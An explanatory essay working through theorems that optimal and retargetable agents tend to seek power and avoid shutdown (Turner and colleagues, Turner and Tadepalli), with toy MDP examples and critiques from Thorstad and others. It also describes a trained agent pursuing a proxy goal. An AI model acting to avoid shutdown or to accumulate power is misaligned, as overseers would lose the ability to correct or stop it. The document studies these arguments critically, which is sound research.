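# Optimal agents in alignment theorems and the policies that gradient descent finds

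## Optimal policies, trained policies and the steps between them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence act as its developers and users intend. Some researchers in the field describe an idealized agent that always takes the best available action for some goal, and prove mathematically what it would do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a well-known example, proves that in many environments the best behaviour for most goals keeps options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

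The systems companies deploy are neural networks, functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A program trains them by gradient descent, repeatedly computing which small change to each parameter would improve a score and making those changes. The trained network is good at the task, often very good, but there is usually no proof that it is the best possible. Whether theorems about ideal agents apply to such networks depends on several separate claims, which a small worked example makes easier to distinguish.

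### A machine with three states

The theorems and the training methods mostly use the same model of a task, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a numerical reward for each state or step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

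Take a sorting machine with three states, one of them shutdown.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | start | 0 | Working |
| Ready | switch off | 2 | Off |
| Working | sort slowly | 1 | Working |
| Working | sort fast | 3 | Working, or Off after a jam (even chances) |
| Off | none | 0 | Off, for ever |

The return of a run is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less: $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

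Sorting slowly for ever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Sorting fast gives 3 at once and then, half the time, the chance to go on, so its value $V$ satisfies $V = 3 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2}V$, and $V$ is about 5.45. Slow sorting wins. From Ready, starting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 2 for switching off. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, and here it starts the machine and sorts slowly. (Mixing the two speeds cannot help, since every finite MDP has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.)

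The answer depends on the numbers. With $\gamma$ below 0.8, sorting fast becomes the better choice. If switching off gave a reward of 10 instead of 2, the optimal policy would switch the machine off at once. Nothing in the definition of optimality favours staying on, so a theorem about shutdown can only cover "most" reward functions, not all of them.

A policy's regret is the return of an optimal policy minus its own return. Starting from Ready, a policy that switches off has a regret of 7, and one that starts the machine and always sorts fast has a regret of about 4.1. A policy that starts the machine and sorts slowly nine times in ten and fast otherwise still has a regret of about 1.55, compared with an optimal return of 9, because each jam is permanent.

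A near-optimal policy has regret below some stated bound. A bound on average regret over the situations that training visits is much weaker than a bound on regret in every state. Suppose the machine always begins in Working. A policy that sorts slowly there never visits Ready, so its regret from that starting point is zero whatever it would do in Ready. If the same policy starts in Ready, it may press the switch and lose 7.

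When the whole MDP is known and small, a computer can solve it by value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value as the highest sum of reward and discounted future value that any action gives. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. For the machine in Working, sorting fast has the higher value in the first three sweeps (3 against 1, then 4.35 against 3.70, then 4.96 against 4.92). Sorting slowly overtakes it in the fourth, 5.46 to 5.23. Stopping after three sweeps would therefore give the wrong action, even though the value estimates had improved with each sweep.

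This method is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate number for every state. There are far too many possible chess positions or paragraphs of English for that. The usual substitute is function approximation, which uses a model with shared parameters, such as a neural network, that treats similar states in similar ways.

### How a network becomes a policy

Feed a description of the state into a network, let its last layer turn the outputs into probabilities over actions, and the network is a policy. Training then goes in a loop. The program samples actions from the network, lets the episode run, scores it, and adjusts the parameters so that higher-scoring actions become likelier. The basic rule is the policy gradient:

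$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy they define. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each parameter. $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is an average over episodes $\tau$ that the policy itself generates, each lasting $T$ steps. At step $k$ the state is $s_k$, the action is $a_k$, and $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the network gave to that action. $G_k$ is the return from step $k$ onwards, and $\gamma^{k-1}$ discounts it back to the start. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the program samples one episode, computes the sum in the brackets, multiplies it by a small learning rate and adds the result to $\theta$. (Maximizing return this way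 is the same as gradient descent on the negative of the return.)

A network controlling the sorting machine in Working begins by picking each speed half the time. In the first episode the machine sorts fast and jams, for a return of 3. Since 3 is positive, the raw formula makes sorting fast more likely, though it is the worse action. Averaged over many episodes, the update favours sorting slowly, but updates from single episodes vary widely around that average. Practitioners reduce this variation by subtracting a baseline from $G_k$, typically an estimate of the state's value under the current policy. Here that value is 6.15, so the jammed episode counts as 3 − 6.15 = −3.15, and the update makes sorting fast less likely.

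A standard output layer gives every action some positive probability, so the network can approach the policy "always sort slowly" but cannot reach it with finite parameters. In this basic scheme, the reward sets the size and direction of a change to the parameters. It is not an input to the network, and it has no role in running the policy once training stops.

Developers apply the same idea to language models. A model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. For the training that follows, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. In the version that Murphy sets out, the reward is zero until the answer is complete. The answer then receives a single score, either from an automatic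 check (a known solution or a set of software tests) or from a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method called GRPO samples perhaps eight answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the group's average, so that the better ones become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, since the policy can otherwise overfit the reward function. With this penalty, the policy that best meets the training target is generally not the one that collects the most reward.

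### Optimal, coherent, reward-seeking

Discussions of advanced AI often slide between three descriptions of an agent.

A policy is optimal for a particular MDP if no other policy has a higher expected return in that MDP. Optimality implies nothing about what goes on inside the system. Calling a policy optimal is also uninformative unless the reward function is specified, because every policy is optimal if every reward is zero.

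A system is coherent if its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences. The classical result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states for preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes). The theorem applies if the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity), small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals (continuity), and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence). Some utility function $u$ then gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected $u$. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes get the high numbers.

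A system pursues the training reward, or is reward-seeking, if its behaviour is driven by its beliefs about what the grader or reward process will reward.

All three descriptions apply to an agent whose utility is the return that its training rewards, whose model of the task is correct, and whose computing power is unlimited. If any of these conditions fails, the three descriptions no longer all apply to the same agent. Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture.

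A two-line lookup table, "Ready: start; Working: sort slowly", is optimal for the sorting machine. It has no beliefs about reward, and it doesn't rank lotteries beyond the choices it faces, so it also fails completeness. By contrast, a planner that knows every number in the table above and calculates how to earn the most reward, but looks only three steps ahead, pursues reward directly. Yet it sorts fast every time, with a regret of 4.1.

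An agent with coherent preferences can easily fail to choose optimally if it has a false belief. Levine imagines a pizza-delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination. The drone can have fully coherent preferences and still leave the pizza in traffic. Some coherent preferences also can't be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose someone wants the sorting machine to sort fast exactly once. The value of a fast step then depends on whether one has already happened, which the reward function can't express unless the designer adds the history to the state.

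*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a policy could do well on its training reward without pursuing it. The policy is trained on one reward function but plans with a different one, represented inside the network. Where the two recommend the same action, the policy's score is the same whichever one it follows, but they can recommend different actions elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to collect keys for their own sake, and in surroundings full of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. That behaviour may well fit a consistent preference for keys, but it is a poor way to earn the reward for opening chests.

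### From the theorem to the trained network

The inference from ideal agents to real systems needs four claims:

1. In environments of a certain kind, optimal agents behave in a certain way.
2. Training reaches a policy that is near-optimal for its reward.
3. The particular policy that training selects also behaves that way in new situations.
4. More capable systems come closer to the ideal.

Turner and colleagues prove a claim about optimal agents. They acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They still "expect the key conclusions to generalize", noting that reinforcement learning researchers aim to push learned policies towards optimality. This is a reasonable hope for a research programme, but as an argument it still needs the other three claims, each of which can fail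 on its own.

Knowing that a policy is near-optimal may not be enough to predict the action that the theorem concerns. Suppose switching off had a value of 8.9 instead of 2. The optimal policy would still start the machine, which has a value of 9, but a policy that switched off would have a regret of only 0.1. If we know only that a trained policy's regret is below 0.2, we cannot tell which it will do. A bound on regret determines the action only when the alternatives differ in value by more than the bound.

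New situations raise a different difficulty, because training may leave the relevant choice untouched, as it did for the machine that starts in Working. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This result no longer requires the agent to pursue the training reward itself, but it does require training to produce something with a goal, which a lookup table lacks.

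Thorstad makes a related distinction between the claim that power would help to realize many goals and the claim that many agents will in fact pursue it. Arguments from the first to the second often assume that agents have goals and optimize them. His example is money, which would serve many of his goals, though he would not rob a bank to get it because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A perfect utility maximizer would also leave the bank alone if its utility gave enough weight to the victims, so the example does not count against optimization as such. It does show that the usefulness of a means, taken alone, does not predict whether an agent will use it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the thesis that power is useful for most goals, but finds such results more predictive where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute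 power.

The claim about capability is ambiguous unless it specifies an ideal. Turner and colleagues mean optimal choice. Levine gives a reason to expect coherence, which is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leave it where it began, but poorer, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they maximized something. Neither consideration shows that a more capable system will pursue its training reward, and progress towards one ideal need not bring progress towards another. The sorting machine's regret falls to zero if its planner looks four steps ahead instead of three, but the key-collecting agent may get better at finding keys without opening more chests.

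## The theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each suggested that highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Sceptics answered that this view projects human drives onto software. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on psychology. They fix an environment, let the reward function vary, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Early drafts assumed that each state's reward was an independent random draw. The version they published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, drops that assumption and relies on the layout of the environment.

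### Options as lists of visits

The paper's running example has eight states, given simpler names here.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Left door, Right door, Off |
| Left door | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right door | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |
| Off | Off |

The Off state represents shutdown. The agent can stay in L1, R1, R2 or Off indefinitely, but it must leave L2 immediately. Rewards are assigned to states here, whereas in the sorting machine they were assigned to actions.

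For a policy $\pi$ that begins in state $s$, the state visit distribution is a list of how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ has a 1 for the state occupied at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2 instead, it makes about 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's return.

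The set of all visit distributions available from a state, written $\mathcal{F}(s)$, therefore precisely defines the agent's options there. Off has one, L1 has two (staying or alternating), and R1 has three, since the agent can also move to R2 and stay there. The theorems can ignore some options, such as alternating between R1 and R2, which is never strictly better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward.

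### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the return an optimal agent could expect from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return obtainable from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The discount weights on all later steps sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

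Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in Off collects the same reward at every later step, so its average reward is a single draw, and the POWER of Off is the mean of that draw, 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so it gets the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the POWER of R1 is the mean of the larger draw, $\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx = 2/3$. The POWER of L1 is between these, at about 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, because an agent there also has two states to choose from but can collect L2's reward only every other step.

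An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition only compares actions and sets no threshold above which an agent counts as power-seeking.

The figures also depend on the distribution. If Off were the only state that ever carried a reward, Off would have the most POWER on the map. A general claim that R1 gives an agent more control than Off must therefore hold for more than one convenient distribution.

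### What "most" means

The theorem uses the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. For example, the function that gives a reward of 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the others has an orbit of 28 members, one for each pair of states. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, going right is the only optimal first move for 10 of them, going left for 8 and shutting down for 7. For the other 3, going left and going right are both optimal.

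A comparison holds for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if at least as many members of *every* orbit favour it as oppose it. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which can be permuted in the same way. The condition is strong in that it must hold for every orbit, but an even split satisfies it, and so does an orbit in which nearly every member is indifferent. The count also gives each member equal weight, and whether it is informative about the reward functions or goals that real systems end up with is a separate question.

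### The swap

Proposition 6.9 implies that going right is optimal at least as often as going left, at every discount factor. The proof pairs up reward functions.

Suppose that under some reward function $R$ going left is strictly better than going right. Exchange the rewards of the two doors, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, and call the result $R'$. Whatever the agent could do in the left room under $R$, it can now do in the right room for the same rewards, because the right room allows every pattern of movement that the left one does. Meanwhile the left room under $R'$ offers only part of what the right room offered under $R$. Writing $V_{\text{left}}$ and $V_{\text{right}}$ for the best return after each move,

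$$V_{\text{right}}(R')\;\ge\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;>\;V_{\text{right}}(R)\;\ge\;V_{\text{left}}(R')$$

So going right is better under $R'$. Swapping twice restores the original function, so the swap takes different left-favouring functions to different right-favouring ones. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many right-favouring functions as left-favouring ones.

If L2 and R2 both have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, going right is better, since the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. The swap turns this reward function into itself, so it doesn't pair it with a function that favours going left. Functions like this one account for the difference between 10 and 8.

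The argument assumes that the right room contains an exact relabelled copy of the left room's options. It also assumes that no other route from Start leads to either set of states, since otherwise the swap could change the value of another action too. Under similar conditions, the same proposition shows that going right tends to lead to more POWER.

Proposition 6.9 does not show that entering a room beats shutting down, because neither room contains an exact copy of the shutdown option. The agent can be in Off from the first step and remain there, but to settle in either room it must first pass through a door, where it can't stay. In one example, every state has a reward of 1 except for a single 0. If the 0 falls on Off, going left is optimal and shutting down is not. If it falls on the left door or on L1, shutting down is optimal and going left is not. In the other five cases both are optimal.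 Cases that favor shutting down over going left therefore outnumber the reverse by two to one in this orbit, for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Thorstad's restatement of the theorem ranks both rooms above shutdown at every discount factor, which is more than the proposition supports.

### Shutdown and the long run

To cover shutdown, Turner and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and consider agents that maximize average reward per step over an endless run. Passing through a door once doesn't affect this average, which depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, called a recurrent state distribution. From Start, the agent can end up staying in Off, L1, R1, or R2, or alternating between states within either room.

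Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. Suppose the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, and neither set shares states with any outcome outside the two sets that could be uniquely best. Then for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal outcome. The argument again relies on the swap, but the swap now has much less to match because the comparison no longer includes the route to each outcome.

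Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single place where the agent can stay for ever. If there is another such place, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one. If there is a third, the tendency is strict, meaning that in some orbits a clear majority favours ending up elsewhere. The example map has four such places, and if rewards are independent and uniform, Off is the best of them about 24% of the time.

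For the sorting machine, the corollary gives at best a tie between Working and Off. If the machine's rewards depended only on states, an agent starting in Ready could end up permanently in only those two states, and swapping their rewards would turn any reward function that favors one into a reward function that favors the other. The prediction that agents avoid shutdown requires several alternatives to shutdown.

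Turner and colleagues consider a position in the video game Pac-Man where turning left means that a ghost kills the player, leaving the game in a final "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. They conclude that for most reward functions, an average-optimal policy doesn't turn left. This has little to do with the game's own scoring, since most of the reward functions they count are nothing like it.

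The corollary concerns where an agent ends up and leaves open most of its actions along the way. A robot that tends not to idle for ever in the centre of a room may still cross the centre or stop there for a while. Shutdown is a special case because an agent that enters Off can't leave, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must have avoided Off throughout.

Optimal agents do not gather POWER at every opportunity. An appendix to the paper describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. Every long-run outcome worth having from the second state is also available from the first. Yet when each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the move towards *less* POWER has a two-thirds chance of being optimal. This is possible because POWER averages how much an agent could gain, while the chance of being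 optimal depends only on which move comes out ahead, regardless of the margin.

### What the proofs assume

Four assumptions limit what one can conclude:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is exactly optimal.
- One set of options contains a relabelled copy of the other, with every visit frequency matching.
- For the broadest result, the one that covers shutdown, $\gamma$ equals 1.

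"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that POWER changes smoothly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a move that strictly increases POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is just below 1. The paper leaves the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work.

The paper concedes that learned policies are rarely optimal and gives an example of how badly POWER can describe a limited agent. At one junction, half of an astronomical number of actions lead to one final state and half to another. At a second junction, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An optimal agent has more POWER at the second junction because it can choose among three final states instead of two. A learner that tries actions at random will almost never find the two rare actions, so it effectively has only one destination at the second junction and is better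 off at the first. The paper sketches a version of POWER that takes the agent's actual policies as an input, but the main theorems don't use it.

The paper's discussion includes an unproved conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The authors add that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower other agents, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Thorstad argues that an agent well placed to achieve its goals has POWER whatever those goals are, including saving whales. He also argues that a proof that agents avoid shutdown mainly helps to explain why a harmful agent would be hard to stop, not why it would be harmful in the first place.

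### Objections about scope

In long online exchanges with Turner, one reader argued that the theorems cover a narrower class of environments than the paper's informal claims suggest, and that readers have to work through about twenty definitions to identify that class.

Randomness is the most damaging case. The theorems allow for chance events, but these make the copying condition hard to meet. Suppose one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. Turning left still leads to one particular "game over" state with certainty. If the player stays alive, no policy can guarantee a particular final state, because the ghosts could be anywhere at the end. Relabelling states can't turn a certain outcome into a spread of probabilities, so the corollary no longer applies. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy.

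Setting $\gamma$ to 1 causes a related problem if the sorting machine can wear out, as most physical machines do. If sorting slowly carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent jam at each step, every policy would eventually end in Off. All policies would have the same long-run average reward, so an agent maximizing that average would have no reason to prefer a million steps of work to immediate shutdown.

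Loops can also prevent the theorem from ranking one branch above another. If one branch has a thousand places to stay and the other is a single loop through three states where the agent can't stop, the theorem doesn't rank the first branch higher, because it contains no copy of the loop. The theorem also doesn't cover reversible actions. If an agent can pick up a tool and put it down again, both choices leave the same destinations open, so there are no separate sets to compare. The paper's bounds imply that such choices hardly affect POWER anyway. If two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$.

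The same reader offered a counterexample: a row of states, each allowing the agent to stay or move on to the next, with shutdown at the far end. Staying in the first state keeps every option open and so has the most POWER. But the best place to stop is usually further along, so most reward functions favour moving on. Turner replied that the example violates the condition that the two moves' destinations must not overlap. He added that the corollary is still correct about where agents end up, since most optimal agents stop before the last state. He argued that choices between survival and death automatically meet the condition, because nothing that happens after death overlaps with staying alive. He agreed that the paper should have explained this better, but maintained that the theorems had proved useful in nearly every environment he wanted to reason about.

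That reply preserves the shutdown result in environments predictable enough to contain the required copies. It doesn't work when the ghosts move randomly, and a real workplace or computer network involves far more randomness than Pac-Man.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose each state includes a log of every command so far, even commands that have no effect because the machine is off. The shutdown branch then contains as many distinct histories as any other, and if each history gets its own independent reward, every state has equal POWER. Turner accepted that one can build such a model and that the tendency towards common means disappears in it.

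Thorstad uses the same dependence in an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces Off with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept the conclusion, which would give designers an easy way to keep agents harmless. The other is to object that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do, and the argument about shutdown also loses its support.

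The second response seems right, and it shows how much the theorem depends on letting every state have its own reward. A reward function that a developer would write, such as one point for each parcel sorted, gives every dream state a reward of zero. Most of its permutations scatter the points over unrelated states, and nobody would choose them.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner at first defended studying optimal policies as a way to simplify the problem. Researchers could work out what happens in the easy case, then ask which conclusions still hold for imperfect agents. Another alignment researcher objected that this doesn't simplify the problem, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation. Such a policy would amount to a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation, which resembles skill only in very small problems.

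Turner later wrote that the objection had been correct and that ignoring it had made his work much less useful. He remains proud of the paper within its scope, but he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and has listed the paper among "irrelevant counting arguments". This is partly because the paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal, an assumption he has disputed since 2022. He still thinks the theorems are relevant to agents that plan with a utility function represented inside them. His next step was to look for a version of the result that does not assume optimality, based on how easily a change of parameters redirects an agent's choices.

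## Power-seeking results for agents that are not optimal

The swap argument works because an optimal agent follows the rewards when they move from one room to the other, and many suboptimal agents would too. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with this weaker property. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

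### The retargetability theorem

Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a procedure produces an outcome in $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter can be a utility function, the reward function that a developer feeds into a training program, or any other setting with entries to shuffle. A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

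$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)>p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

The $n$-fold version requires $n$ such permutations for each orbit, which is a set of settings that differ only by shuffling. It adds the conditions that every shuffled setting belongs to the range under consideration, and that two different permutations never turn settings that favour $A$ into the same result, even if they start from different settings.

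Under these conditions, Theorem 3.6 guarantees that in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove this, suppose $k$ settings in an orbit favour $A$. The first permutation maps them to $k$ distinct settings that favour $B$, since a permutation never maps two settings to the same one. The second maps the same $k$ settings to another $k$ that favour $B$, and the last condition ensures that these don't overlap with the first $k$. Together, the $n$ permutations give $nk$ distinct settings that favour $B$. The proof does not involve rewards, MDPs or optimal choice.

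The count also strengthens the earlier theorem for optimal agents. On the map with two rooms, where Off is one of four places where the agent can stay forever, avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward for at least three-quarters of every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings. The ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

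| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer's choice | Boltzmann chooser's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | death | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | death | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | apple | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | over 99.9% | 100% |

The maximizer chooses death under two of the six permutations and survival under the other four. In each of the two where it dies, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's gives a permutation where it survives, and these swaps produce each of the four survival permutations exactly once. The maximizer is therefore 2-fold retargetable from death to survival.

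A Boltzmann chooser picks each ending with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually takes the best one but sometimes errs. It shows the same pattern, with four rows favouring survival and two favouring death. The satisficer picks at random among all endings with a utility of at least 3. It favours survival in only two rows and is indifferent in the other four. (The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's table gives it a two-thirds majority, which their figures don't support.) The theorem requires at least twice as many rows to favour survival as favour death, and it still holds for the satisficer only because no row favours death.

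Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimize utility, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options. The quantilizer result assumes that every option starts out equally likely. More generally, they prove the tendency for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. A procedure that ignores utility and picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies, because it survives two times in three whatever the setting.

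A maximizer, a minimizer and a random chooser all "tend to seek power" here because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. Averaged over the six rows, every procedure in the table leads to death exactly one time in three. This must be true of any procedure that depends only on utilities, because the shuffling puts each ending in each position equally often.

All these procedures choose an ending and then bring it about without fail. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing an ending at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who pressed buttons at random would soon die. The theorem therefore relaxes the assumption that the agent chooses well, but applying it to these procedures still assumes that the agent can carry out whatever it chooses.

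Some procedures don't qualify. A "stubborn" chooser picks death under every setting, so permuting the settings never changes its choice. A system that only imitates human players doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't depend on a utility function.

The prediction also depends on what the parameter describes. Suppose a game character has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If a procedure is retargetable over moves, it tends to choose a move other than "down" under most settings and die, because four of the five moves are not "down". If it is retargetable over final outcomes, it tends to climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and consider retargetability over moves less worrying but less useful. Anyone applying the theorem to a trained system has to know whether the system is retargetable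 over moves or over outcomes.

One simple learning algorithm is provably retargetable. It has 100 trials to choose among five actions, each with a fixed reward. On most trials it repeats the action that looks best so far, and with probability $\epsilon$ it explores. The probability that it learns to choose the best action is at least $1-(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$, or about 92% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The learner is therefore 4-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four, even though it can fail to find the best one. But its task is only one step long, so it can reach every option with a single action.

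### Montezuma's Revenge

A harder test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player needs a key to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a reward, given at step 1,000, that adds a fixed amount for each item the player then holds, with a separate amount for each type of item. They treat the four amounts as the parameter and ask whether shuffling them can redirect training from policies that stay in the first room to policies that leave it. The trained policy need not pursue the reward, as long as changing the reward changes the policy's behaviour.

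DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published experiments on this game, so it never collected even the first key. The imagined rewards are given only for collecting items, so DQN would receive zero reward throughout training and learn the same behaviour whatever the four amounts are. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that no reward of this kind would get DQN out of the first room. It is therefore not retargetable away from that room, but only because it explores badly.

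They then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and reach a sword. If it stays in the first room, they argue, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. This argument is loose because their list of reachable inventories includes holding both items at once, and an agent that could do that would leave under any positive values, even without the swap. The conclusion that a better explorer passes the test is still plausible. They also judge, without proof, that Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, should be even more retargetable.

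The theorems about leaving the room apply to exact maximizers, which find the best possible final screen by exhaustive search. If any screen can carry any reward, the settings that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by an enormous factor, roughly the ratio of screens outside the first room to screens inside it. If the reward depends only on the four amounts, the guaranteed factor falls to three. The game and the agent are the same in both cases, so most of the apparent strength of the tendency came from allowing a separate reward for every screen.

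From these cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that "increasingly impressive algorithms" will be increasingly retargetable. They reason that a good training method is useful because developers can point it at many tasks. They also speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals in a capable agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They predict that advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that seek power for most reward functions.

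The first speculation fits the contrast between DQN and better explorers, but retargetability is relative to two particular sets of outcomes. A training method could learn any of a thousand tasks on demand, yet changing the task reward might have no effect on whether the resulting system accepts shutdown. That would happen if developers gave every system the same training to accept being switched off, whatever its task. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* raises the related possibility of an agent that is averse to seeking power as such. It suggests that if an attraction to power were just as likely as an aversion, such agents might still lean towards power on balance. Developers who train for the aversion are trying to make it more likely than the attraction.

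A single exception can also break the theorem's premise. If every item is worth zero, shuffling the values leaves the reward function unchanged, so a method that stays put under this reward function can't be retargetable over any range of settings that includes it. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the all-zero reward for this reason.

They also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches one with a power-seeking tendency will acquire the tendency after finitely many steps. This would cover value iteration stopped early. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify how many steps are enough, and in the sorting machine the first three sweeps all gave the wrong action.

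Thorstad's broader objection to theorems in this family is that an argument for catastrophe needs agents that seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Leaving a room in a video game is a very mild form of power-seeking, and the theorem provides no scale for extrapolating from it to disempowerment.

### Near-optimal in every state, or only on average

None of these results uses regret. A small example shows how much of the original conclusion still holds if we know only that regret is low.

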